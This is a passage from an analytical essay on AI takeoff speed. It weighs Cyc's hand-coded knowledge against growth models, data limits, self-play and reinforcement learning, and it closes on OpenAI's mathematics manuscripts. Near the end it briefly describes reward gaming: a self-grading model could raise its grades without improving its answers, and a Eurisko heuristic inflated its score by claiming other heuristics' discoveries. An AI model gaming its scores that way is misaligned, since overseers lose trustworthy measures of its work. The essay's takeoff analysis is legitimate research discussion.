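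Cycorp could have told these explanations apart fairly easily by hiding 90% of the knowledge base, measuring how well Cyc read unfamiliar text, then restoring the knowledge in stages and measuring again. If performance rose faster with each stage, Cyc probably needed more content. If it levelled off well before all the knowledge was restored, more of the same content wouldn't have helped. Allowing far more computing time at each stage would have shown how much the inference engines limited performance.

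Lenat had described a suitable test. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. He thought such questions were impossible for statistical methods and trivial for a system that knew a few things about police and demonstrators. Liu found no published score for Cyc on questions of this type. In 2015 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc, which made it very hard for outsiders to tell what the project had achieved.

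The best published evidence that Cyc's content was useful comes from the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors used it to search patient records. Lenat said that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer their questions were already in the knowledge base when the project began, which suggests that its general knowledge carried over to a new subject. But people who said they had worked at Cycorp wrote anonymously online that programmers often built custom solutions to get projects working, and that it was hard to tell how much of the result came from Cyc's common-sense knowledge. Neither account has been independently confirmed.

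Lenat said in 2023 that language models, which are trained on ordinary text, often handled English better than Cyc. This is strong evidence against his theory that hand-coding has to come first. It is weaker evidence about Cyc's format, because the models also took in far more text than Cyc's coders ever encoded.

Combining Cyc with a language model, as Lenat and Marcus proposed, would help to show why Cyc didn't learn and reason on its own. Suppose the model accurately translated a large library into Cyc's language, and Cyc's inference engines could search the result. If Cyc then began to learn and reason on its own, it had mainly lacked content. If it could reproduce the library but still couldn't work out what happens to a melted statue, it had the wrong kind of knowledge.

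## Whether a constant rate of new knowledge means a slow takeoff

The published counts don't settle whether Cyc's coders kept up a constant pace, but suppose that coders in general do. Let K be the number of items a system knows and c the number that people add each year. Then

dK/dt = c,

and after t years the system knows K0 + ct items, where K0 is the number it started with. Doubling takes K/c years, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. At 800,000 items a year, roughly Cyc's average, it takes 37.5 years to get from 30 million items to 60 million, and another 75 to reach 120 million. Growth as a percentage of what the system already knows keeps falling towards zero.

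If the stock of knowledge K grows at a constant rate c, its growth is not explosive. But takeoff would be slow only if c is small, capability rises in step with K, the workforce stays the same size, and the system learns nothing by itself. A steady pace of work by each coder does not guarantee any of these conditions.

### How big the constant is

Suppose a machine of about human ability learns at a constant rate and needs another 100 million items of knowledge to get far beyond that level. This would take a century at a million items a year, but only about five weeks at a billion a year, which is a fast takeoff by the usual definition.

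Whether a constant rate of new knowledge means a slow takeoff depends on both the rate and how much knowledge is still missing. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated how much a person knows, but not how much more a machine would have to know to far surpass people. That amount might be small. By Lenat's account, Cyc could answer doctors' questions at the Cleveland Clinic after its coders enlarged the knowledge base by only half a percent. At a constant rate, each doubling of a machine's knowledge takes longer than the last, but this slows takeoff only if the machine has to double what it knows.

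In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines that AI systems make AI research ten times as fast without changing the shape of its progress curve. Each year would then bring as much progress as a decade at the old pace, which Ord thinks would be enough to introduce many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

### Steady input, uneven results

Capability may not rise in proportion to knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected each added piece of knowledge to help more than the last until a program became competent, and their remarks on search suggest one reason. The time a task takes often grows exponentially with its size. Faster or more numerous processors divide that time by a constant, whereas knowledge may "chip at the exponent". For example, a problem that requires ten successive choices with ten options each has ten billion possible sequences.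 A rule that eliminates six of the ten options at every step leaves about a million, nearly ten thousand times fewer. The next piece of knowledge added might not reduce the number further.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also point out that a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences from pairs of entries. If a knowledge base's value lay in these pairs, its value would grow as the square of the number of entries, and so as the square of time if entries were added at a constant rate. That is faster than linear growth but much slower than exponential growth. This estimate is also generous, because most pairs, such as a fact about coke and a fact about grebes, yield nothing of interest.

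A threshold can turn steady input into a sudden jump. Fermi had calculated that his reactor would reach one between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. While k, the number of neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, a neutron from outside the reactor produces 1 + k + k² + … neutrons in total, or 1/(1 − k). That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99, and 1,000 when k is 0.999. At k = 1 the sum has no limit. In Yudkowsky's account, the neutron count climbed and then levelled off each time Fermi's team pulled the control rod out a little further, but after one more pull of twelve inches, it kept climbing.

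Adding knowledge by hand at a constant rate could still lead to a fast takeoff if each new item let the system work out others, and if the number it worked out per item rose as the knowledge base grew. The coders would see modest returns for decades, until the system needed no more coding. Cyc never reached such a point, so nobody knows whether a hand-coded system has one. If it does, and the point is near human ability, AI would arrive late and then take off fast.

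Returns to knowledge can also diminish. Yudkowsky notes that giving a fixed chess program exponentially more computing power increases its search depth only linearly. If capability similarly rose with the logarithm of accumulated knowledge, progress would keep slowing even with a constant supply of new knowledge. A defender of slow takeoff could reasonably argue that returns to knowledge diminish in this way, but a constant rate of supply is no evidence that they do.

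Whether growth is linear depends on the scale. Ord's example is the Elo rating used in chess, which is a logarithm of playing strength. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 40 points every year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds grow exponentially, rising tenfold each decade. Neither scale is the true one, so anyone who says that capability will rise linearly has to say what they are measuring. A count of assertions is not obviously a better measure than the alternatives.

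### A larger workforce

How fast hand-coding goes depends on how many coders there are. If L is the number of workers and c now stands for what each of them adds in a year, then

dK/dt = cL.

Cyc took about 2,000 person-years. A hundred thousand machine workers as skilled as Cyc's coders, each doing a person-year of work in a year, would finish it in about a week. If a person-year means 2,000 working hours and the machines never stop, they would need 40 hours.

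Current forecasts include workforces of that size. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026 by FAI, an American technology think tank, predicted that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading AI laboratory would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it machines. This prediction is about research and engineering, and it may be wrong. But a takeoff begins, by definition, with AI of about human ability, and software is easy to copy, so people will probably put the copies to work.

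The week is still far too optimistic, partly because much of the work has to happen in order. A coder can't enter a rule about smelting until somebody has created the concepts it uses. If just 1% of the 2,000 person-years consists of steps that each have to wait for the previous one, those steps alone take 20 years, with any number of workers. If it is a tenth of 1%, they take two years. (Faster workers would shorten both figures, but more workers wouldn't.)

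Combining several people's knowledge is also difficult, and Lenat and Feigenbaum list it among the problems that builders of such systems have to solve. One solution, which they thought poor, was to have everyone take turns. Many projects appointed a "czar" to discuss every entry with the experts. Eurisko checked new entries against written constraints on what each slot could hold. Cyc relied on its size, since coders who copy and edit an existing record mostly keep its meanings as well. None of these would obviously work for 100,000 coders starting at once, when there is hardly anything to copy. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought it possible to design a community of only about a hundred agents working in parallel for most technical tasks that people don't yet understand very well. A hundred coders would need 20 years to build Cyc.

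If the assertions still had to be checked by hand, a hundred people, each spending a minute per assertion, would need two and a half years to check 30 million.

Finally, coders can write down only what somebody knows. At Cyc's average rate per person-year, 100,000 workers would produce 1.5 billion assertions a year. Lenat estimated that a typical person knows 100 million, which the workers would pass in under a month. After that, they would spend more and more of their time looking for knowledge to record. The example is also somewhat circular, because a machine that can do a Cyc coder's job must already have the common sense it is writing down.

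These objections rule out the week, but they don't restore the constant rate. Economists often describe such limits with an equation from Charles Jones, which Ord sets out:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, β is above 0. Cyc had about 53 workers on average between 1984 and 2022. If λ were one half, 1,900 times as many workers would be only about 43 times as fast, and would finish those 38 years of work in ten or eleven months.

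The equation also shows how a constant rate might arise. If β is 1, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas exactly cancels the help researchers get from earlier ones, so A drops out of the right-hand side. Technology then advances linearly if the number of researchers is fixed.

But this result assumes a fixed number of researchers. Ord describes a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which AI systems do the research and A measures how efficiently their software runs. Each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A, and the power of A on the right-hand side becomes 1 + λ − β, which equals λ when β is 1. If λ is one half, A grows as the square of time, and if λ is 1, it grows exponentially. A field that advances linearly with human researchers could therefore advance much faster with AI researchers, even if ideas are just as hard to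 find. However, the model leaves out the knowledge that researchers need, and the additional AI researchers may all lack the same facts.

### Learning in proportion to what is known

Lenat and Feigenbaum expected a system to learn faster the more it knew. The simplest way to combine that with a constant rate of coding is

dK/dt = cL + aK,

where a is the number of new items a year that the system learns for each item it already has. Starting from K0 items, the solution is

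K(t) = (K0 + cL/a) e^(at) − cL/a.

Suppose coders add a million items a year, a is 0.1 a year and the system starts with no items. Then K(t) is 10 million × (e^(0.1t) − 1). The system's own yearly additions, aK, equal the coders' additions, cL, when K reaches 10 million items, after about 6.9 years.

| Years from start | Items coded by hand (millions) | All items (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
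| 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 17 |
| 20 | 20 | 64 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,474 |

After 50 years of writing at a constant pace, people have written about 3% of the system's knowledge. In the first year, the total is only 5% above a straight line. Nobody could have detected that difference with counts as rough as Cyc's, so a few years of apparently linear growth would not show that growth will stay linear.

In this model, a system that starts from nothing reaches the crossover after (ln 2)/a years, whatever the value of cL, so adding coders doesn't bring it nearer. Ten times as many coders would give the system ten times as much knowledge at every date, but coding and learning would still contribute in the same proportions. The coding rate does affect the date if, as Lenat believed, a system learns nothing until it has some minimum amount of knowledge. If that minimum is 50 million items, coders adding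 a million items a year would take 50 years to reach it, and ten times as many coders would take five years.

The growth in this example is still too slow for a fast takeoff. Once learning dominates, K grows by about 10% a year and doubles every 6.9 years, so a thousandfold increase takes about 70 years. For K to double every 25 days, a would have to be about 10 per year. Self-learning therefore refutes the claim that growth must be linear, but growth could still be slow, depending on a, which a self-improving machine would try to raise.

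Cyc's value of *a*, the fraction of its knowledge base that a system adds by itself each year, must have been close to zero. If *a* had been 0.1, a base of 30 million assertions would have gained three million a year without any coders.

A knowledge base can also grow exponentially without the machine learning anything, if the knowledge earns money that pays for more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes such a loop in a set of models of AI progress. More capable AI raises a firm's revenue, the revenue pays for more data, and the data makes the AI more capable. Suppose each item in a knowledge base earned $1 a year, and its owner spent all the income on new items at $5 each, roughly what Cyc's cost after 2001. The number of items, K, would then grow at a rate of dK/dt = 0.2K and double about every three and a half years. People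 would still write every entry, each at a constant pace, but the owner would keep hiring more of them.

### When design cannot replace content

There is a version of the argument that works. Suppose a system needs content and good design in fixed proportions, like a recipe. Let A be its capability, D the quality of its design and K its content, all measured so that

A = min(K, D).

If people supply content at a constant rate c, A can never exceed K0 + ct, however much the machine improves D. Economists call such inputs strict complements, meaning that more of one can't make up for a lack of the other.

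Few inputs are as strict as that. Cunningham and colleagues give a milder example, in which a program has two necessary parts and the computing costs of the parts add up. If the parts have efficiencies A1 and A2, the efficiency A of the whole is given by

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2.

Suppose A1 and A2 both start at 1, so that A is 0.5, and AI can improve only A2. Raising A2 to 10 brings A to 0.91, and raising it to 100 brings A to 0.99, but A can never pass 1. At the start, a 1% improvement in A2 raises A by 0.5%. When A2 is 100, the same improvement raises A by only about 0.01%. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls unless AI starts to improve the other part too. A spurt can also end because a part reaches its own ceiling. If a piece of code already runs at half of the chip's maximum efficiency, even a much more intelligent AI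 can at most double its speed.

If content is the part that the machine can't improve, the same formula gives a speed limit. How tight the limit is depends on how far design can substitute for content. A standard formula for this is

A = (½K^ρ + ½D^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other. It is 0 for strict complements and 0.5 for two parts whose resource requirements add up. In the table, K, D and A all start at 1, then design improves while content stays the same.

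| Elasticity of substitution | Capability after design improves 1,000-fold | Highest capability that design alone can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

At any elasticity below 1, capability (A) has a limit that rises in proportion to content (K), so a constant supply of new content eventually produces linear growth. But at an elasticity of 0.91, capability could first rise 395-fold on the content the machine already has, if design (D) could improve ten-billionfold. An observer would not call that rise a slow takeoff just because capability had a limit.

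If the elasticity of substitution between content and design is exactly 1, a fixed supply of content puts no ceiling on capability. Suppose capability is K^0.9 × D^0.1, where K is content and D is design, so that a 1% increase in content helps nine times as much as a 1% improvement in design. If design doubled every month, capability would double every ten months with no new content. So even if Hanson is right that content matters more than architecture, a fixed supply of content might not determine how fast capability grows.

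Nobody has measured this elasticity for content and design, and it surely differs between subjects. It is close to zero for strangers' names, which can't be worked out by reasoning, and very high for arithmetic. Chess is somewhere in between. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, which ran at 11.8 billion operations a second and had an Elo rating of around 2,700, with a later program, Deep Rybka 3, which was rated 3,202 while running at 2.4 billion operations a second. Better software more than made up for having a fifth of the computing power. This is only indirect evidence about content, because the scarce input was computing power and the later program may also have contained more chess knowledge.

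Better design may also make each item of content more useful. Learning twice as much from every book is much like having twice as many books. If the product D × K is what matters, improving D relieves a shortage of K, even when the system can't do without content. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of good data among the possible bottlenecks, but also cite an argument by Ho and others that most progress in AI algorithms has worked this way, so data would not become a bottleneck.

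To slow self-improvement, a limit on new knowledge must also apply to knowledge that AI research needs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. A machine might know nothing about how hospitals or building sites work and still be good at AI research. Lacking that knowledge would slow its effects on the world, perhaps for a long time, but not its self-improvement.

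### Growth classes and the time round the loop

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if the percentage growth rate rises with the level already reached while outside inputs, such as human labour, stay fixed. They roughly estimate that AI research does not meet that condition today. But Ord shows that a takeoff can be fast without accelerating in this sense. He sorts growth by how the rate of improvement, dA/dt, depends on the level A.

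| Rate of improvement in proportion to | How A grows over time | Infinite in a finite time? |
|---|---|---|
| a constant | linearly | no |
| √A | as the square of time | no |
| A | exponentially | no |
| A log A | doubly exponentially | no |
| A² | hyperbolically | yes |

Ord finds which kinds of growth become infinite at a definite date by adding up the time each small gain takes. If the rate is a constant k, every unit of A takes 1/k years, so infinitely many units take forever. If the rate is A², a unit takes about 1/A² years at level A. These times shrink so quickly that the total, starting from A0, is 1/A0 years. Ord calls this singular growth. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation would stop fitting before that date, but it might fit well over much of the growth.

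Ord's main objection to such models is that improvement comes in steps. A laboratory designs a system, trains it and uses it to design the next one. He calls the time this takes the generation time. If there is a minimum generation time, only finitely many steps fit into any finite period, and each step adds a finite amount, so singular growth is impossible however large the steps become. He proves that singular growth requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up without limit.

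The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both requirements, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on and so double their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. He expects some to fall to seconds, such as the time needed to rewrite the software around a model, while developing a new method of making chips takes decades. Improving only the quick parts would soon stop producing gains.

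Singular growth is hard to achieve, but that gives little support to the case for a slow takeoff. If each loop took a month and doubled capability, growth would be exponential rather than singular, and takeoff would still be fast. Ord finds it quite plausible that progress will speed up as machines take over the research, settle into an exponential much steeper than the present one, and then level off as it nears some ceiling. He lists several possible ceilings, including training data, which may lack information about many subjects, especially information that people can't easily put into words.

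Ord doesn't discuss hand-coding, but in his framework a fixed supply of outside content would set a minimum generation time. If each step needs m new items and items arrive at a rate of c a year, no step can take less than m/c years. With a million items a year and 500,000 needed per step, there can be at most two steps a year.

A constant rate of new knowledge makes capability rise linearly only if each step adds a fixed amount. If each step adds half of the starting level, capability is 11 times its starting level after ten years. If each step instead adds half of the current level, capability is about 3,300 times its starting level, although the same ten million items have arrived. Ord thinks it quite plausible that each step adds a fixed proportion. Someone defending linear growth could suppose that more capable systems need larger batches of items. If a system that is twice as capable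 needs twice as many new items for its next step, that step takes twice as long and adds twice as much, so growth is still linear. In every case, growth depends on the gain per item, which can change even when items arrive at a constant rate.

### The conditions for a speed limit

It is possible to state exactly what a slow takeoff would require. Let K be the content a machine has when it reaches about human ability. Let N be the smallest amount with which a system of any possible design could be far beyond human ability. Let S be the stock of useful content that the machine could absorb almost at once, and let c be the highest rate at which the rest can arrive. If N is greater than K + S, the takeoff lasts at least

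(N − K − S)/c years.

Four conditions have to hold for this to come to years or decades.

- The machine can't produce the missing content itself.
- The machine's progress doesn't raise c much, whether by adding workers, by earning money to hire them, or by speeding up whatever process supplies the content.
- No improvement in design makes the missing content unnecessary, so N stays well above K.
- What remains after the machine has absorbed S is large compared with c.

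For example, if K is 100 million items, N is 200 million, S is zero and c is a million a year, takeoff lasts at least a century. If the machine can quickly absorb 95 million of the missing items, the minimum falls to five years. If c then rises to 100 million a year, the minimum falls to 18 days. The formula gives only a minimum total time, so even a century-long takeoff might consist of 99 years of little change followed by a sudden rise.

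Hand-coding fits these conditions badly. If people already know the missing content, much of it is probably in writing, and a machine of human ability can read it. The main exception is the unwritten common sense that Lenat set out to collect, but a machine wouldn't have reached human ability without most of that. If nobody knows the missing content, coders can't supply it either. With no other source, the takeoff would never finish, which is a much stronger claim than that it will be slow. The results of physical experiments that take months to run and that no one can predict are a better candidate for an input that could meet all four conditions.

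## Whether machines can gain knowledge that nobody coded by hand

Since Lenat started Cyc, researchers have built programs that learn from text people wrote, from games against themselves, and from problems whose answers a computer can check. The programs that learn from text show that nobody has to enter knowledge piece by piece, though their knowledge still comes from people. Self-play and checkable problems also give reason to doubt that knowledge has to come from outside the program.

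### Learning from text

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, to make the token that actually came next more likely. The error on each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms, the error is 4.6 if p was 1% and 0.7 if p was 50%.

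Suppose a news story begins, "Thieves melted down the bronze statue and sold the". Grammar allows "statue" as the next word, but "metal" is much more likely. To predict this reliably, a model needs something in its weights that has the same effect as the rule that a melted statue is no longer a statue, which Cyc's coders left out. The reporter doesn't state the rule, but it affects which words people write, so a large collection of text contains evidence for it.

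Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a program needed common sense before it could read. Next-word prediction avoids this requirement because a model can start with random weights and predict badly, and training can use its errors to adjust the weights. The model can learn which words are common, then some grammar, then facts that reduce its remaining errors.

Lenat believed that statistical methods could never work out whether "they" meant the police or the demonstrators. WinoGrande is a large set of such questions, each with two possible answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a score of 81.5% for its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro after next-word training alone, though some of the questions may have been in the training text.

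The table compares the model with Cyc.

| | Cyc in 2022 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content supplied | 30 million assertions | 33 trillion tokens of text |
| Where it came from | about 2,000 person-years of work on the project | mostly people writing for other readers |
| Form in which the system stores it | formal statements | 1.6 trillion weights |
| How the system uses it | more than a thousand specialised inference engines | one neural network |

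Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, use a rule of thumb that a token is about 0.8 of an English word, which makes 33 trillion tokens roughly 26 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, full time, would need about 880,000 years to read them. Writing them at a thousand words an hour would take 13 million person-years. People therefore put far more labour into the model's content than into Cyc's, but they had already done that work for other reasons. The content still came from outside, as premise 2 requires, but it arrived faster than people could have coded it by hand.

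How much a machine learns from text also depends on the machine. DeepSeek trained a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on almost as much text as the larger one. On a test of short factual questions, the smaller model scored 30.1% and the larger one 55.2%. On difficult reasoning problems, they scored almost the same, 86.9% and 87.5%. Size isn't the only factor, because the smaller model also slightly outscored an older DeepSeek model with more than twice as many weights.

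The code for learning from text can be very short. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) describes a 200-line Python program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains and runs a tiny model of this type without outside libraries. Karpathy calls the file the complete algorithm and everything else "just efficiency". At fifty lines to a page it would fill four pages, close to the single page Hanson imagined in 1998 for a field with only a few big insights.

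But someone who has read those four pages still knows far too little to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. "Efficiency" includes many small discoveries, and *DeepSeek-V4* states that two techniques kept the model's training stable even though nobody fully understands why they work. Hanson was right that building these systems takes many little insights, but few of them are the kind of facts about the world that Cyc's coders entered, because the model gets those from the text.

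### How much text is left

A machine that reads faster than people write will eventually run out of text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that text on the web grows roughly linearly, while the computing power used for training grows exponentially. This revives premise 3 in a better form, in which the limit is how much everyone publishes rather than how much one team can type in.

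In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts only text of good enough quality and allows for training on it several times. They gave an 80% chance that developers would begin using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the central estimate.

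In 2022 they had forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They revised this after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock about fivefold. Evidence that models can usefully train on the same text several times raised it by another factor of two to five. The revised figure, from 2024, could also change, but researchers still use it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* for the claim that computing power is outgrowing the supply of text.

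A standard formula shows what happens when text runs short. If N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, the average error is approximately

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E, A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Once D stops growing, a larger model can shrink only the middle term, so the error can't fall below E + B/D^β. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that larger models could still bring gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computing power before levelling off. More text helps slowly too. If β is about 0.3, halving the last term takes ten times as much text. If text accumulated at a constant rate, a stock that took ten years to write would take another ninety to grow tenfold.

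The formula was designed for models that read each text once. Xu and colleagues trained models repeatedly on a fixed collection and found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones, which the formula does not predict. They also helped models learn more from the same text by adding a task to the usual training. The model predicts each next token from a copy of the passage with random tokens hidden, which makes it harder to rely on memorised passages. They estimate that this helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. Their experiments used at most 400 million tokens, so the result may not hold for trillions.

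*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) tests a different method, which adds machine-written reasoning to the training documents. One model trained on 10 billion tokens of text four times over. Another trained on the same documents with the reasoning added, which made them long enough to use up the same training budget in a single pass. The first model's scores levelled off or rose slowly, while the second's kept rising, especially in mathematics. However, the program that wrote the reasoning had learned from a much larger stock of text, which weakens the evidence that a model can learn more from a fixed stock.

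Some critics of fast takeoff conclude that limited data rules out exponential growth. They argue that faster chips and better algorithms would only produce today's models sooner, because both depend on data and models already train on much of what people have written. Recording everyone's daily life would add little, since people have already condensed most of what they know into writing. Once a machine had learned what people know, it would have to make its own discoveries by testing ideas in the real world. The critics therefore expect growth to level off at about the sum of human knowledge.

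The weak step is the claim that better algorithms can't reduce the need for data. The formula above describes one family of learning methods, and people learn from far less text. BabyLM, a contest in training models on small datasets, allows up to 100 million words, roughly as many as a child has encountered by early adolescence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on over 200,000 times as much text. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because children also see and touch things, and evolution may have built much of what they need into the brain. Still, it shows that a system can reach human ability without that much text.

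Even if growth levelled off where these critics expect, one machine would hold roughly all of humanity's knowledge, which is more than Bostrom required for weak superintelligence in his content-overhang scenario. The critics have a stronger case about growth beyond that point, because text alone doesn't give a machine new observations.

### A program that learned Go without human games

DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go better than any person without studying any human games (Silver et al., 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). Its single neural network took a board position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. The network started with random weights, so its first moves were random.

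In each position, the program searched ahead with 1,600 simulations guided by the network. This search produced better move probabilities than the network alone. After the game, training adjusted the network to match the search's probabilities and to predict the winner. The improved network then guided a better search in the next games, which produced better probabilities for further training.

The program played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained a similar network to predict the moves of human experts. That network started out stronger and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day. At least in Go, the program didn't need human examples, and training on them eventually led to weaker play.

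AlphaGo Zero used experience inefficiently. It played 4.9 million games, which would take a professional playing ten a day over 1,300 years. It could play so many because Go has fixed rules, and a computer can work out exactly what follows from each move with almost no computation. The game also has a clear winner, so nobody has to judge the play, and the program's opponent was always about as strong as it was. Eurisko had the same advantages in Traveller.

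Self-play can still leave gaps in what a program learns. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent against KataGo, a very strong Go program that also learns through self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by steering them into positions that KataGo badly misjudged, probably because they seldom came up in self-play. A human player later learned the strategy and won with it.

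Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero looked far more like his view than Hanson's, because it had discarded centuries of accumulated human knowledge and played better as a result. Hanson considered it a very small piece of evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. Go is narrow, as Hanson said, but the program shows that when the rules are fixed and complete, a machine can produce its own content faster than any human could code it.

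### What a closed system can learn

AlphaGo Zero may seem to refute the argument that a sealed-off AI can't add to its own complexity, but the argument survives in a precise form. Let W be some fact about the world, X the text a machine has read, and Y anything the machine produces from X alone. Then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. However cleverly the machine processes the text, its output can't carry more information about the world than the text did.

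But information can be present and still be very hard to extract, as with the best move in chess. The product of two 300-digit primes determines its factors, but nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer in a typical case, even though checking a proposed answer takes only one multiplication.

A verifier is a procedure that checks whether an answer is right. A model can use one to teach itself by trying a problem many times, keeping the answers that pass and training on them. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct. After training, the success rate on similar problems might rise to one in ten, and the model might solve problems it could not solve before once in a thousand attempts. The rules of the subject determined the answers from the start, but training reduces the computation the model needs to find them.

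A working verifier is therefore a good answer to the closed-system objection, but only for questions that the machine's existing information can settle. These include many questions in mathematics, but not whether a new drug causes headaches, unless somebody has already collected the relevant data. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) makes the related point that an algorithm can check mathematics but that there is no objective standard for ordinary prose.

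### Models that learn from their own output

Models that learn from their own output can get worse if nothing checks that output. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. One passage that began as a discussion of medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails by the ninth generation.

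One cause of this model collapse is that rare things disappear by chance. Suppose one sentence in a million mentions a certain fact, and the next model learns from a million generated sentences. There is about a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case later models cannot recover it. Each generation loses some of the unusual facts, which often make a large body of knowledge valuable.

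However, the experiment replaced most or all of the original text in each generation, and developers have no reason to discard theirs. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of it, the damage was much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens when generated data is added to all the earlier data. In a simple mathematical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data is replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its original level if the data accumulates. They found a similar pattern in experiments with text, molecules and images.

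This reply shows that developers can prevent a collapse, but not that a model gains anything from reading its own unselected output. Something has to sort the good output from the bad before a model can gain from it. Developers still take the risk of collapse seriously. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, reports that the company filtered automatically generated pages out of its web data to reduce that risk.

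### Tasks that a model sets itself

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. People usually choose the tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025), one model both invented the tasks and solved them.

Each task involved a short Python program, an input and an output. The model had to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fitted some examples. A computer ran the code to check the answer. When the model invented a task, its reward was one minus the fraction of its attempts at that task that succeeded, or zero if none did. This encouraged it to set problems it could solve only occasionally, because it could learn little from trivial or impossible ones.

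The researchers provided one trivial starting program and no problems for people to solve or label. On standard coding and mathematics tests, models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion weights gained an average of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 percentage points, respectively. This suggests that more capable models benefit more from the method, rather than all improving at a constant rate. But "zero" refers only to the data for this stage, since the models had already learned from a large amount of human text and code.

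It's also unclear how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model can already do. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models often solved more problems when both had hundreds of attempts.

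On one view, reinforcement learning improves existing abilities more than it creates new ones. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training might raise the 1% to 80%, which is a large practical improvement, but the model could already solve the problem. If training also makes its attempts less varied, the model can lose rare solutions to other problems.

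Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, answered that other researchers had stopped training too early and used too narrow a range of tasks. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest, so Yue and colleagues' result seems to reflect the training methods they tested more than a general limit.

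The distinction also matters less when the process repeats. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from moves that its own search had found, which looks like sharpening, yet many rounds of this turned random play into superhuman play. It matters more whether each round makes new problems solvable, as it did in Go. Nobody has shown that this works as reliably for open-ended tasks.

DeepSeek trains its 2026 models by scoring easily checked answers with simple rules or test cases. For other tasks, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model grades its own answers against written criteria, and training improves both its grading and its answers. The company says the method needs few human annotations. It extends training on a model's own answers beyond mathematics and code, but the model might learn to get higher grades without giving better answers, much as one of Eurisko's heuristics raised its score by taking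 credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Open mathematical problems can show whether a machine has passed the frontier of human knowledge, which tests with known answers can't. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to something the company thought worth publishing.

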